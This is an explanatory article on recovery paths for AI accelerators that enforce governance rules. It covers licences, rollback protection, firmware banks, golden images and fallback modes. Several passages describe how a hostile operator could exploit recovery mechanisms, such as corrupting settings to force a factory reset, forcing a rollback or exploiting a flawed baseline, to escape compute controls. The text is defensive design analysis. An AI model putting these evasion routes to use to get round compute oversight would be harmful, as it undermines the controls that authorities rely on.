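# Recovery paths and override keys for AI accelerators that have locked themselves down

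## What a lockdown is and why a governed accelerator needs a way back

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix calculations behind modern AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples, and the largest training runs use many thousands of them together. Because frontier AI depends on these chips and few companies make them, some researchers want the chips to enforce rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a requirement to hold a current licence. A *governed accelerator* is a chip that enforces rules on its own use and can refuse to run. It is in *lockdown* when it refuses normal work. The cause may be a broken rule, a missing authorisation, an ordinary fault or a sign of tampering, and these can look much alike to a technician at the rack.

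The *operator* owns or runs the chip, and may want to escape the chip's rules. The *authority* is the party or group whose signature the chip accepts for rules, firmware or emergency overrides. A *recovery path* is any route by which a locked-down chip can return to use. Designers need to provide at least one, because otherwise a firmware bug, a sensor error or a lost key could force the operator to scrap a lawful and very expensive machine.

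### The parts that decide whether a chip runs

Firmware is the low-level code, stored on a device, that starts and manages the hardware. An accelerator typically has several components, each with its own firmware. Anyone who can replace that code can change what the chip does, so many devices check it every time they start. The check uses a digital signature, a number that the signer computes from the file with a private key and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. A device with *secure boot* runs only firmware that carries a valid signature from the manufacturer.

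The *root of trust* is the small part of the chip that makes the first check, usually a little unchangeable code and a stored key. Nothing comes before it to check it, and everything else relies on it working correctly.

*Rollback protection* adds a minimum version number, which the device keeps in protected memory. The device rejects any older firmware, even if its signature is genuine, so that nobody can reinstall a version with a known security flaw. Chips often keep such values in *one-way fuses*, bits that the chip can set once and never clear. *Attestation* lets outsiders check which firmware the chip has loaded, because the chip produces a statement signed with a secret key that stays inside the hardware.

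### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The main proposal for a governed accelerator is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British state research funder. The design has two main components.

A *guarantee processor* is a small, openly auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against the rules. In stronger versions, it sits on the only path for data and instructions entering the accelerator, so it can hold traffic back as well as observe it. A *secure enclosure* is a physical shell around a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect a breach and permanently disables the accelerator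 before the intruder can extract its keys or switch off its rules.

Rules have to change as AI changes, so the guarantee processor accepts updates, but only with the authority's signature. (The authority may be a group, under a rule that at least k of n named parties must sign.) Signed updates alone do not bind anyone, though. An operator who dislikes a new rule can simply decline to install it. Petrie and Aarne's remedy is the periodic licence, a signed message that lets the chip run for a fixed time and that also names the oldest firmware version allowed. The chip works only while both of these conditions hold:

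t − t₀ ≤ L and v ≥ v_min

Here t is the present time, t₀ the time the current licence began, L the length of the licence, v the firmware version on the chip and v_min the minimum version the licence names. The time comes from a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles. The counter's weakness is that an operator can save up running time by leaving the chip idle. A licence can arrive by any channel, including a file that somebody carries into a site without internet access.

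Under this scheme, the authority stops a chip by not renewing its licence, without having to send a command. The chip cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from an outage at the authority's offices, a lost signing key or a courier who failed to turn up, so any of these leads to lockdown once the licence expires.

With three-month licences, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten that delay but burden operators with constant renewals. They also leave less time to repair a breakdown in the licensing service before lawful chips begin to stop.

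Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for a flexHEG system. The list includes a secure update process, rare false alarms and little effect on hardware reliability, but no goal for bringing back a chip that has locked itself down in error. That gap is understandable in a first sketch of an architecture, but it matters because even rare false alarms will regularly lock some chips when hundreds of thousands are in use.

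### How a valid update locks a chip

Suppose a governed accelerator is running firmware version 7 under a ninety-day licence. The authority finds a vulnerability in version 7, signs version 8 and announces that all new licences will require at least version 8. The operator installs version 8 with sixty days left on the current licence. The root of trust verifies the signature and starts the new firmware, and the chip raises its stored minimum version to 8.

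A bug in version 8 makes the routine that reads new licences reject every one. The licence already on the chip is still valid, so work continues and nobody notices. Sixty days later the operator loads a renewal. The chip rejects it, the old licence expires, and the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator.

Every check has worked as designed. A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file works. The operator has broken no rule, the chip is healthy and the enclosure is intact.

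The accelerator's protections now block the repair. Reinstalling version 7 would fix the fault, but rollback protection rejects it as too old. A new licence would not help, because version 8 cannot read licences. A technician cannot open the enclosure and reprogram the chip by hand either, because the sensors would register this as an attack and a tamper-responsive design would destroy the accelerator.

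The remaining option is a corrected version 9. If version 8 can still accept updates during lockdown, version 9 fixes the problem within hours. If the lockdown also blocks the update routine, the chip needs help from something other than its own main firmware. The same would be true if a slightly worse mistake had kept version 8 from starting at all.

In a fleet of 9,000 such chips, all on version 8 and with renewal dates spread evenly over the ninety days, about 100 lock every day until somebody finds the cause. Chips that have not yet reached their renewal date can take version 9 normally, so the sooner the cause is found, the fewer chips need special treatment. A cautious operator who had stayed on version 7 would gain little, because the next licence requires version 8 and the chips would stop without a new licence. The authority can help that operator by issuing licences that still accept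 version 7, but this does not unlock the chips already locked, and it leaves open the hole that version 8 was meant to close.

### The owner as adversary

Makers of servers and personal computers have dealt with broken firmware for decades. The standard American guidance is Special Publication 800-193 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in final form in May 2018. The public draft, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), is built on three principles: protect firmware and critical data from corruption, detect corruption when it happens, and recover from it. The draft covers graphics processors along with storage controllers, network controllers and other devices, and it is an obvious starting point for a designer of governed accelerators.

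The ordinary firmware security model only partly carries over to a governed accelerator. Regenscheid treats authenticated and authorised updates as separate mechanisms, and in ordinary practice different parties handle them. The manufacturer signs an update to show that it is authentic, and the owner or the owner's administrator decides whether and when to install it. Both want a working machine with sound firmware, and the attacker is a third party, either an intruder or malware that has got into the system.

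The owner of a governed accelerator may be the attacker. The rules exist to stop the operator from doing certain things with the chip, but the operator has physical possession of it, controls the building and the power supply, and can take as long as an attack requires. This affects every part of the subject, because some practices that are sound elsewhere can't be relied on here.

On an ordinary server, someone who can open the case and press a recovery button is probably entitled to do so, so designers can reasonably treat physical presence as a kind of permission. On a governed accelerator, presence is not evidence of permission, because the operator is always present. A server's owner also has no reason to break the firmware on purpose, but an accelerator's operator has a strong one if they know that a damaged chip restarts under looser rules.

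The meaning of "recovery" also changes. Regenscheid's draft explicitly limits it to restoring firmware code and critical data to a state of integrity. A chip with a lapsed licence may have intact code but no permission to run, and a mechanism that restores permission needs different safeguards from one that restores code. A design can repair code correctly and still have no way to recover from a lapsed licence. Worse, it can let a code repair restore permission unnoticed.

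How hostile an operator to plan for depends on the setting. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who do not mind being seen. A recovery path that leaves an unforgeable record does much to deter a covert operator, such as a company under domestic regulation with a lot to lose, but little to deter a state that has decided to abandon a treaty. Against such a state, the path must be impossible to use without the authority's approval, however skilled and well funded the person trying it.

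Operators will also want assurance that the authority cannot use a recovery mechanism to spy on their chips or seize control of them. The flexHEG design goals rule out backdoors for secret surveillance or control, and an undocumented route into a locked chip would be such a backdoor, whatever the intentions behind it. Recovery paths therefore have to be public and open to audit, and the designer must assume that the operator has read the documentation.

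### Defeat and stranding

A recovery design can fail in two ways. *Defeat* means that the operator can use the chip in a way the rules forbid. Returning a chip to service with its rules still in force is not defeat. *Stranding* means that a lawfully used chip stays locked because every recovery path fails. A chip that locks because its operator broke a rule, and stays locked, is not stranded, because the system is working as intended.

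Adding a recovery path makes stranding less likely, at least if the paths do not share a weakness, because stranding requires every path to fail. It also makes defeat more likely, because defeat requires only one path to be compromised. A designer who thinks only about reliability will keep adding paths, while one who thinks only about security will remove them until the first bad update leaves a data centre full of chips that cannot be recovered.

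Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers might accept a flexHEG system that adds 1–2% to their costs in typical scenarios, 5% where regulation demands it, and 20% with high-level political backing. Permanently losing one chip in fifty raises the hardware cost of each remaining chip by about 2%, which uses up the ordinary allowance before anyone has paid for the guarantee processor or the enclosure. Temporary lockdowns also add to the burden, though less. These figures are guesses, too rough to design to closely, but they suggest that permanent stranding has to stay well below 1% of a fleet if operators are to accept the system willingly.

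The danger of a method for defeating a lockdown depends mostly on whether it scales. Attacking an enclosure takes laboratory work on each chip, whereas a flaw in a software recovery path may open every chip of the same model with almost no extra work after the first. Such a flaw is also likely to go unnoticed for longer than one that strands chips, because operators complain at once when their chips are stranded but keep quiet when they have escaped the rules. Recovery paths deserve at least as much scrutiny as the rules they suspend, but they are likely to get less because they are rarely used.

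### Where things stand in December 2026

As far as public evidence shows, nobody has deployed a flexHEG-type system, though an early prototype exists that relies on measurements of power use. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027, but they estimated that a version built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on it to when such chips displace older ones at the frontier. Firmware could arrive much sooner. They suggest that modified firmware on existing accelerators might be able to require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, which would make lockdown and recovery practical concerns without any new chips.

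Many of the necessary components are already in use. When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the field in April 2025, secure boot and rollback protection were established techniques, and Nvidia supported attestation of its devices, even at sites without internet access. Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The chips lacked a guarantee processor controlled by anyone other than the manufacturer, and an enclosure to protect it.

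American law is moving towards tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to detect advanced AI chips smuggled to China and other barred destinations. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The bill's text had not yet been released, though it could be released within days, so the Act is not yet law and its final wording may differ from earlier drafts.

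The drafts do not require remote shutdown, and a chip could comply without being able to lock itself down. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that covered chips going abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally ...". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from the companies concerned and location signals from the chip. The last option is the strictest, and it would only require a GPU to report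 its location when it comes online.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This is similar to the periodic licence in the flexHEG design. A lawful operator whose licence failed to arrive, or whose chip failed to read it, would need a way to get the chip working again.

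## Which lockdowns can be undone, and what state to restore

A locked chip can return to service only if it still has working hardware, code that can accept a repair, and a public key to verify the repair, and if somebody still holds the matching private key. Different causes of lockdown take away different items on this list, so a designer has to sort lockdowns by cause before choosing a recovery mechanism, and then decide how much the restored chip may do.

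### Lockdowns by cause

| Cause | What the chip still holds | What it can still verify | Recovery that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted firmware | Rules, licence and keys, if they sit apart from the damaged code | Signatures, through the root of trust, which also detects the damage | Automatic reload of a good copy, or a signed image from outside |
| Valid but wrong rule | Everything, including the wrong rule | Everything, and every check passes | A corrected rule or an override, signed by the authority |
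| Expired licence | Firmware, rules and keys | A new licence | A new licence |
| Failed clock | Firmware, rules and keys, but no reliable time | Who signed a licence, but not whether it is in date | A licence that answers a fresh challenge from the chip |
| Lost authorisation data | Firmware, and perhaps the authority's public key | New signed data if the key survives, otherwise nothing | Reissued data, or factory service if the key is gone |
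| Authority unable to sign | Everything | Any signature, but none arrives | A backup signing key, or fallback rules that need no new signature |
| Tamper response | Possibly nothing | Nothing that outsiders can rely on | None: the operator needs a new chip |

An incident can fall into two rows. The faulty version 8 described earlier left chips with an expired licence, but a new licence could not fix the problem because the cause was a bad update.

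Engineers understand corrupted firmware well. The code no longer matches its signature, so the root of trust can reject it and load a spare copy, usually by switching firmware banks, without anyone's approval. A lockdown caused by an expired licence is even simpler to undo because nothing is broken.

A failed clock is harder to handle, because if chips kept running without a working clock, operators would have a reason to disable clocks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that does not depend on the date. It places thousands of small circuits throughout the chip, each controlling some essential logic. Each circuit generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to a stored allowance, which falls by one with every operation. An old licence does not work because the number has changed.

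The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a power cut locks every chip on the site, including chips that had days of allowance left. With a thousand circuits per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would need ten million licences to restart. The operator can't stockpile these licences because the random numbers they depend on do not exist yet. Petrie suggests preparing for a broken network link with licences that last for days, and with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Long licences would not help after a power cut, though couriers still would.

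In one variant of the design, a counter stored in one-way fuses replaces the random number, and each licence burns a fuse. Petrie allots 2,000 fuses to five years of daily licences, which leaves about 175 spare. A recovery procedure that needs several licences per incident uses up some of these spares, which can't be replaced.

Lost authorisation data can be easy to restore or impossible to recover from, depending on which data is lost. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier proposal to enforce licences through firmware on existing chips, lists secure non-volatile memory among the features a chip would need. The chip will run only with an unused licence, so it must keep a record of the used ones. If that record is damaged, the chip cannot distinguish a new licence from a used one and has to refuse both until the authority reissues the record. If the chip has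 also lost the authority's public key, no message from outside can restore it, because the chip cannot verify that the message came from the authority.

Petrie guards against this by hardwiring the public key into the circuit, so nobody can overwrite it, but the manufacturer can't replace it either. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the private keys that sign licences, working chips would be permanently disabled, and proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Regenscheid's draft of the American firmware guidelines also permits a key store that the manufacturer can update. This allows a stolen key to be replaced, but the store may also be easier to tamper with. It is less useful against a lost key, because the chip accepts a new key only if an old one authorises it. Somebody has to put a second key on the chip, and store its private half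 elsewhere, before the first is lost.

An authority can also fail to sign even when it has all its keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a treaty under which every state in a small group must approve each new set of rules, and each set lasts about three months. If negotiations over the next set fail, every chip under the treaty locks down. In a worse case, one state has secretly learned to escape the rules on its own chips, so it can refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Hardware cannot settle such a dispute, but the designer can choose what a chip does when no signature arrives.

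### Permanent disablement

A tamper response that destroys the chip is meant to be irreversible. Petrie and Aarne list three methods: discharging capacitors through critical components, setting large numbers of one-way fuses across the chip, and igniting a reactive material on its surface.

A milder response erases the chip's secret keys. This leaves the circuits intact, but the chip can no longer prove its identity or decrypt any firmware encrypted under those keys. The manufacturer could in principle load new keys, and operators will ask for this after a false alarm. Designers should be very reluctant to offer it, because an attacker could open the enclosure, alter the hardware, report a sensor fault and receive a modified chip with fresh credentials. To rule that out, the manufacturer would have to inspect the chip so closely that a replacement would probably be cheaper. For planning purposes,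 operators should therefore expect to replace a chip whose keys have been erased, just as they would one with burnt-out circuits.

Because destruction is permanent, its trigger deserves most of the attention. Tamper sensors run on a battery when external power is off, so somebody has to decide whether a flat battery counts as tampering. If it does, a shipping delay can destroy a container of lawful chips, but if it doesn't, an attacker can wait for the battery to drain. A sensible compromise is to respond to weak signs, such as low voltage or an odd temperature, with a reversible lock and an inspection, and to reserve destruction for strong signs, such as a broken sensor mesh. However, Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of active sensing at around a millisecond, and a chip that waits for better evidence may lose the chance to react at all.

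### Why a wrong rule is the hard case

Suppose the authority means to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations but signs a file that sets the cap at 10²³. Every chip that installs the file will then block lawful work.

In Regenscheid's draft, recovery starts when the device detects corruption or an authorised person orders a recovery. Detection relies on signatures, hashes, checks that a value has the right format and falls within a permitted range, and watchdog timers that notice when a device fails to start. None of these catches the mistaken cap, because the signature is genuine, the number is in range and the chip starts normally. Regenscheid recognises that somebody can make "well-formed, but incorrect" changes to a device's settings and proposes requiring authorisation for sensitive ones, but that doesn't help here because the authority authorised the mistaken cap.

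The draft lets a device treat its settings as known to be good once it has restarted successfully with them. But a chip with the mistaken cap also restarts successfully, and if it then copies its current settings over its backup, it destroys its only good copy. A governed accelerator should keep the previous rules until the new ones have been through a period of ordinary work and at least one licence renewal, because the version 8 bug would have passed any shorter test.

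A chip should not revert to its old rules just because it is refusing all work. Its internal state is the same whether it is wrongly refusing a lawful job or rightly refusing a forbidden one, so an operator could restore the old rules by submitting forbidden jobs until the chip reverted. The judgement that a rule is wrong has to come from outside the chip. Regenscheid recommends that administrators be able to force a recovery when no detector has fired, which makes sense on a server. On a governed accelerator, the administrator works for the operator, so the chip should act only on a corrected rule or override command signed by the authority.

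A wrong rule is worse if it blocks the updates that could correct it. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who approves later updates and how many signatures those need. If a new rule set requires six signatures out of seven, but two of the seven public keys are mistyped, only five parties can produce signatures the chip will accept. No further update can pass, and the chip reports no fault.

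Two precautions address most of these problems. Before adopting a new list of approvers, the chip can require a test message signed under that list, which would have exposed the mistyped keys. The code that accepts repairs should also not depend on the rules it may have to repair. Regenscheid's draft similarly requires that a device not rely on policies stored in its own critical data when it restores that data. For a governed accelerator, this means that no ordinary rule change should be able to disable the mechanism for receiving the next one.

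### How much to give back

Once a repair is possible, the designer has to specify which state it restores. Regenscheid lists several options, including the last good state, factory defaults, the newest firmware and a starting point chosen by the owner, but leaves the choice to manufacturers. The draft's example of a simple procedure tries the last good state first, then older saved states, then a remote copy, and finally factory defaults. Ordinary computers work similarly. Samsung's *NIST requirements* describes laptops that restore damaged security settings from protected backups and can also return to factory defaults.

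Factory defaults are a poor last resort for a governed accelerator. A factory reset restores the chip's original rules and removes any restrictions the authority has added since the sale, so an operator could escape those restrictions by deliberately damaging the chip's settings. A safer principle is that an automatic repair must never leave the chip with more permission than it had just before it locked. The repair should keep the same rules and minimum version number, and add no time to the licence. Granting more permission should require a new signature.

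Within that limit, there are four main choices.

Restoring *full use* is appropriate for a chip that has received a valid new licence and runs current rules. Restoring it automatically after a fault is reckless, because anyone who can trigger the recovery gets access to everything the rules were protecting.

Restoring *the last accepted rules* is the natural remedy for a wrong rule. Rollback protection need not prevent this, because the authority can sign the old rules again under a higher version number. This option can be abused to keep old rules in force after they should have lapsed. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approving states extend the current rules when no agreement is in sight. They point out that one state could publicly accept a stricter rule, secretly sign an extension of the old one and run some of its data centres under the old rule. Restoring old rules also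 reopens any hole the new ones were meant to close.

*A throttled mode* lets the chip work at reduced speed. In both *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip whose licence has run out may either stop or continue at lower performance.

*A diagnostic mode* accepts repairs, reports the chip's state and does no useful computing. It suits a chip whose firmware is damaged or whose fault nobody has identified. It is also the best state for preserving evidence. Regenscheid warns that overwriting the firmware during recovery can destroy traces of an attack, which the authority will want when it decides whether a lockdown was an accident.

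The trade-off between these modes is easy to put in numbers. Let n chips spend T days in a restored state that runs at a fraction s of full speed. An operator who has abused recovery to do forbidden work gains

s × n × T

chip-days of computing, while a lawful operator in the same state loses

(1 − s) × n × T.

With 1,000 chips, 30 days and a speed of 20%, a cheat gets 6,000 chip-days instead of 30,000, and a lawful operator loses 24,000. The two quantities always add up to n × T, so each chip-day the designer denies a cheat is also lost to a lawful operator. Honest failures will probably outnumber attacks, which is a reason to choose a generous mode, but a chip-day of forbidden training may do far more harm than the loss of a lawful one. Throttling also doesn't stop an operator from making up the lost speed with more chips, since five recovered chips at 20% do roughly the work of one at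 full speed.

A restored state that limits the kind of work, not just its speed, can improve on this trade-off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, a data store shared by the whole chip, to one eighth slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but hardly affected text generation. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly slowed text generation but hardly affected prompt processing. The added circuitry is tiny, and software cannot access it.

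A throttled mode could therefore keep some services running at nearly normal speed while making other work very slow. It is less clear whether throttling could single out training, because Ma and colleagues chose workloads that run finished models. Training, like prompt processing, pushes large batches of data through big matrix multiplications, so cutting cache capacity would probably hurt it, but a designer would have to measure this. The method also needs a new chip design. Ma and colleagues developed it mainly as a brake on dangerous AI systems, so they assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, but a determined owner might try.

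### A minimum rule set that nobody can revoke

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first flexHEG report, takes the idea of a limited mode further. It proposes a baseline, a simple, restrictive set of rules that a chip reverts to when its licence or its full rules expire. The report compares these rules to a bill of rights because the authority could never take away the computing they allow.

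This is very attractive for recovery, because expired licences, destroyed signing keys and deadlocked negotiations would no longer stop a chip completely, and no human would have to act. Aarne and Petrie add that a baseline broad enough for most uses other than AI research could make their extension procedure unnecessary. States might also be more willing to accept rules made by majority vote if the worst outcome for a dissenter were the baseline rather than a disabled data centre. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

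The first report suggests permitting two kinds of work. One is any workload on a small cluster, on the reasoning that a few chips can do little harm and that bad actors can get a few ungoverned chips anyway. The chips would have to verify that their cluster is small and that its outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips with built-in networking limits do not exist yet. The other is specific workloads that the authority has signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that serve finished models could then routinely run without a licence. But an approval that nobody can withdraw is risky, because a model's dangers may come to light long after its release.

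Petrie and Aarne, who describe the minimum as a throttled mode, say its level is hard to set. The authority has little left to withhold if the minimum is too generous, and operators are hardly better off than with no minimum if it is too strict. Their more serious objection is that nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

The authority can pressure an operator who declines an update only by withholding the next licence, but a chip with a baseline keeps running without a licence, and the baseline is designed so that no one can take it away. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 16 chips, and a flaw in the bandwidth check lets a thousand such clusters work together as one machine of 16,000 chips. The authority signs a fix, and honest operators install it. An operator who wants the large machine can decline the fix, let the licence lapse and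 keep using the flawed baseline.

More careful engineering makes such a flaw less likely but doesn't solve the problem, because the right that protects a lawful operator from an abusive authority also lets a dishonest operator avoid a patch. Even a baseline without bugs may not stay safe for the chip's working life. Aarne and Petrie observe that computations below a fixed limit may become dangerous as algorithms improve. They conclude that a baseline would be very hard to build into early flexHEG systems, although later ones might add it.

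For a first generation, a temporary fallback looks more defensible. Each licence could state what the chip may do after the licence expires and for how long, for example 30 days at 20% speed on small clusters, followed by diagnostic mode. The chip would measure this period in powered-on time or operations, so a restart could not reset it. An operator who refused a patch could exploit a flawed fallback only until the period ended, and the authority could correct the terms in the next licence. The fallback would carry lawful users through an outage or a few weeks of political deadlock, but it gives up the bill of rights, so the chips would still end up locked if the authority lost its keys for good.

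## Automatic fallback between firmware banks

A chip can recover from a failed firmware update by itself if it has kept a copy of the old firmware. The usual design has two *firmware banks*, each large enough for a complete copy, and the chip runs one copy at a time. Switching back to the other bank requires a restart but no new signature, technician or network link, so it is the quickest recovery path. On a governed accelerator, it can also restore an older version without anyone's approval.

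### How a chip tries out an update

Suppose a chip is running version 7 from bank A when version 8 arrives.

1. The running firmware writes version 8 into bank B. Bank A is untouched, so a power cut at this point does no harm.
2. The root of trust checks the signature and version number of the new copy.
3. The chip marks bank B for trial and stores a limit on the number of attempts, say three, in memory that survives a restart.
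4. The chip restarts from bank B and a *watchdog timer* begins to count down. This is a separate circuit that resets the chip unless the firmware responds in time, so it catches firmware that has frozen as well as firmware that has crashed.
5. If version 8 passes a health check, the chip makes bank B its normal choice. If the timer runs out first, the chip resets and counts a failure.
6. After the third failure, the root of trust returns to bank A and version 7.

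MCUboot, an open-source program that loads firmware on small devices, swaps the old and new copies and boots the new one as a test, according to Trusted Firmware's *Boot Loader*. The new firmware can then mark itself "OK". If it hasn't done so by the next restart, MCUboot swaps the old copy back. With only one attempt, a power cut during the test would also cause good firmware to be replaced, which is a good reason to allow several.

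On the Jetson line of small computers for robots and other machines, the first code to run marks the current firmware bank invalid, and a later boot stage marks it valid again, according to NVIDIA's *Update and Redundancy*. If the chip fails between these two steps, the bank stays marked invalid and the chip tries the other one. If it finds no usable bank, it enters a recovery mode and waits for outside intervention.

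### Golden images

Once an update is known to work, many designs copy it over the old version so that both banks match. A *golden image* is a separate copy of the firmware that normal updates never overwrite, so it survives a bad update that has reached both banks. The manufacturer installs it at the factory, and the root of trust loads it only when the ordinary banks have failed.

A golden image also lacks every security fix released after it was made. If an image from 2026 can still run the accelerator in 2030, the operator can use it to exploit any flaw that the manufacturer has patched in those four years. Rollback protection would normally reject such an old version, so the designer has to exempt it, but exempting a complete working version would undo the protection.

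A limited golden image avoids most of this problem. Microchip's *4.3 Mutable Code/Data Recovery* suggests the stored copy could be a reduced version of the firmware, meant only to let the system start an update. On a governed accelerator, this reduced image would report the chip's state, then verify and install a signed replacement, while the hardware kept the main computing circuits switched off. The remaining danger is a flaw in the golden image's update code. Nobody can patch that code, so it should be small and thoroughly audited.

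Spare copies also need testing, because an operator who has never tried one may discover a fault only during an emergency. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its GB200 systems warns that, in release 1.3.2, updating GPU firmware from the recovery bundle may fail an integrity check.

### What NIST asks of automatic recovery

Regenscheid's draft of the NIST guidelines, which may differ in places from the final text, separates requirements from recommendations and options. A device that detects corrupted code must be able to start restoring an authentic version. An attack that corrupts the running firmware must not by itself make the device unrecoverable, and the device must protect any locally stored recovery copy from unauthorised changes. The update mechanism must survive a power cut during a write.

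Having two banks does not by itself satisfy these requirements. If the running firmware can write freely to both, a single attack can corrupt both, so the root of trust should control writes to the spare bank. Regenscheid recommends, but does not require, protecting the recovery copy independently of the running firmware.

Under the draft, an update mechanism *must* be able to block an unauthorised return to a version with a known weakness, but a recovery process only *should* protect against one. This is reasonable for an ordinary server, where an old version that works may be better than a dead machine. Both should be requirements for a governed accelerator, because otherwise an operator who can't install an old version through the update process can try to install it through recovery.

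Regenscheid permits a device to recover without telling or asking anyone, because automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many machines at once. The draft also recommends logging each recovery and notes that some owners prefer to wait for an administrator, who can investigate first. It warns that restoring the same vulnerable version may lead to another attack and another recovery. On a governed accelerator, this cycle could suit the operator, who might be the attacker.

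### What accelerator servers do now

An AI server contains many separately programmed parts, and they do not all have the same protection. The sample output in NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists firmware for a GB200 compute tray's four GPUs, two CPUs, several management and control chips, and network cards.

On BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, the baseboard management controller (BMC, a small computer that looks after the card) and the root-of-trust chip each hold an active and an inactive copy of their firmware. According to NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations*, an update goes to the inactive copy, and after one successful boot the card automatically overwrites the old version with the new one. NVIDIA's release notes show that the same kind of background copying has been available on DGX H100 and H200 servers since BMC version 23.09.20.

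Administrators of GB200 and GB300 systems can also start the copy themselves. NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* gives examples for CPU and BMC firmware but not GPU firmware. In its sample run, the BMC copy took about seven and a half minutes, and the inactive bank showed no version number until the end, so the machine probably has no usable spare while the copy runs.

Tenstorrent's AI accelerator cards use MCUboot for their management firmware. Tenstorrent's *Bootloader Architecture* describes a main copy stored inside a microcontroller and an update copy stored in a separate flash chip, so the failure of one chip need not destroy both copies.

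A fallback may have to cover several components at once. NVIDIA's *Using the Bootloader Recovery Mechanism*, for an older automotive computer, describes a mechanism that groups components into two chains and boots one whole chain or the other. If each chain has one corrupted component, the machine cannot boot, even if every component has a good copy in one of the chains. Choosing the best copy of each component separately would avoid this, but could combine versions that nobody has tested together.

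That is a practical concern on the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server. Some older and newer versions of its GPU firmware use incompatible data structures, and NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the server tells administrators to install an intermediate version first. The GPU tray also accepts updates only as a whole. Since the July 2026 bundle, one component that carries signals between chips cannot be rolled back with the rest, even though its version number has not changed. So a designer can't assume that returning to the old bank restores the whole machine to its old state.

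The owner of a DGX B200 server can force a downgrade to an older firmware version, and the May 2025 firmware guide has a chapter on how to do it (NVIDIA, 2025). Jetson has a command that selects the bank for the next boot. Both features are useful for repairs and testing, but a governed accelerator would have to remove them or require the authority's signature.

### What counts as healthy

A health check can only catch faults that it triggers. Jetson restores the valid mark when the boot process reaches a late loader, before the machine has done any useful work. This check catches firmware that can't start, but the version 8 described earlier would pass it, because it started normally even though it could not read new licences.

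A governed accelerator needs a broader test. Before confirming an update, the new firmware could run a short computation, verify a test licence, and check a signed update file without installing it. The licence check would have exposed the version 8 bug within minutes. The update check matters most, because firmware that can still accept an update can be repaired even if everything else is broken.

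The designer also has to decide who reports the result. MCUboot lets new firmware mark itself as healthy, so a version with a faulty health check may approve itself. Software on the host server could provide a second check, for example by detecting that the chip no longer works with its drivers. But the operator controls the host and could withhold approval to force the chip back to its old version. The decision should therefore depend on tests inside the chip, and the host's report should go into a log for the authority to read.

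The trial should begin when the firmware first runs, rather than when the operator installs it, because a chip could otherwise spend the whole trial waiting for a restart. On GB200 systems, new firmware stays "pending" until a reset or power cycle. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* requires administrators to cut power to the whole server before new root-of-trust firmware takes effect.

### A fault that reaches both banks

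Suppose version 21 of the firmware adds a rule that, starting ten days after release, the chip must refuse any job that lacks a registration number. The firmware mistakenly looks for the number in the wrong place. The chip, like BlueField-3, copies an update to its second bank after one successful boot.

| Time | Event | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 02:00 | The operator begins installing version 21 | 20 | Being written |
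| Day 0, 02:13 | The chip restarts from bank B with the watchdog running | 20 | 21, on trial |
| Day 0, 02:16 | Version 21 reads the licence, completes a test job and passes | 20 | 21 |
| Day 0, 02:25 | The chip finishes copying version 21 to bank A | 21 | 21 |
| Day 10, 00:00 | The rule takes effect and the chip refuses every job | 21 | 21 |
| Day 10, 00:20 | The operator restarts the chip, which boots normally and refuses every job | 21 | 21 |
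| Day 10, 00:40 | The operator tries bank A, with the same result | 21 | 21 |

The chip lost its only good copy of the firmware nine minutes after the health check, nearly ten days before anyone could see the fault. The watchdog never fired because the firmware was running and responding.

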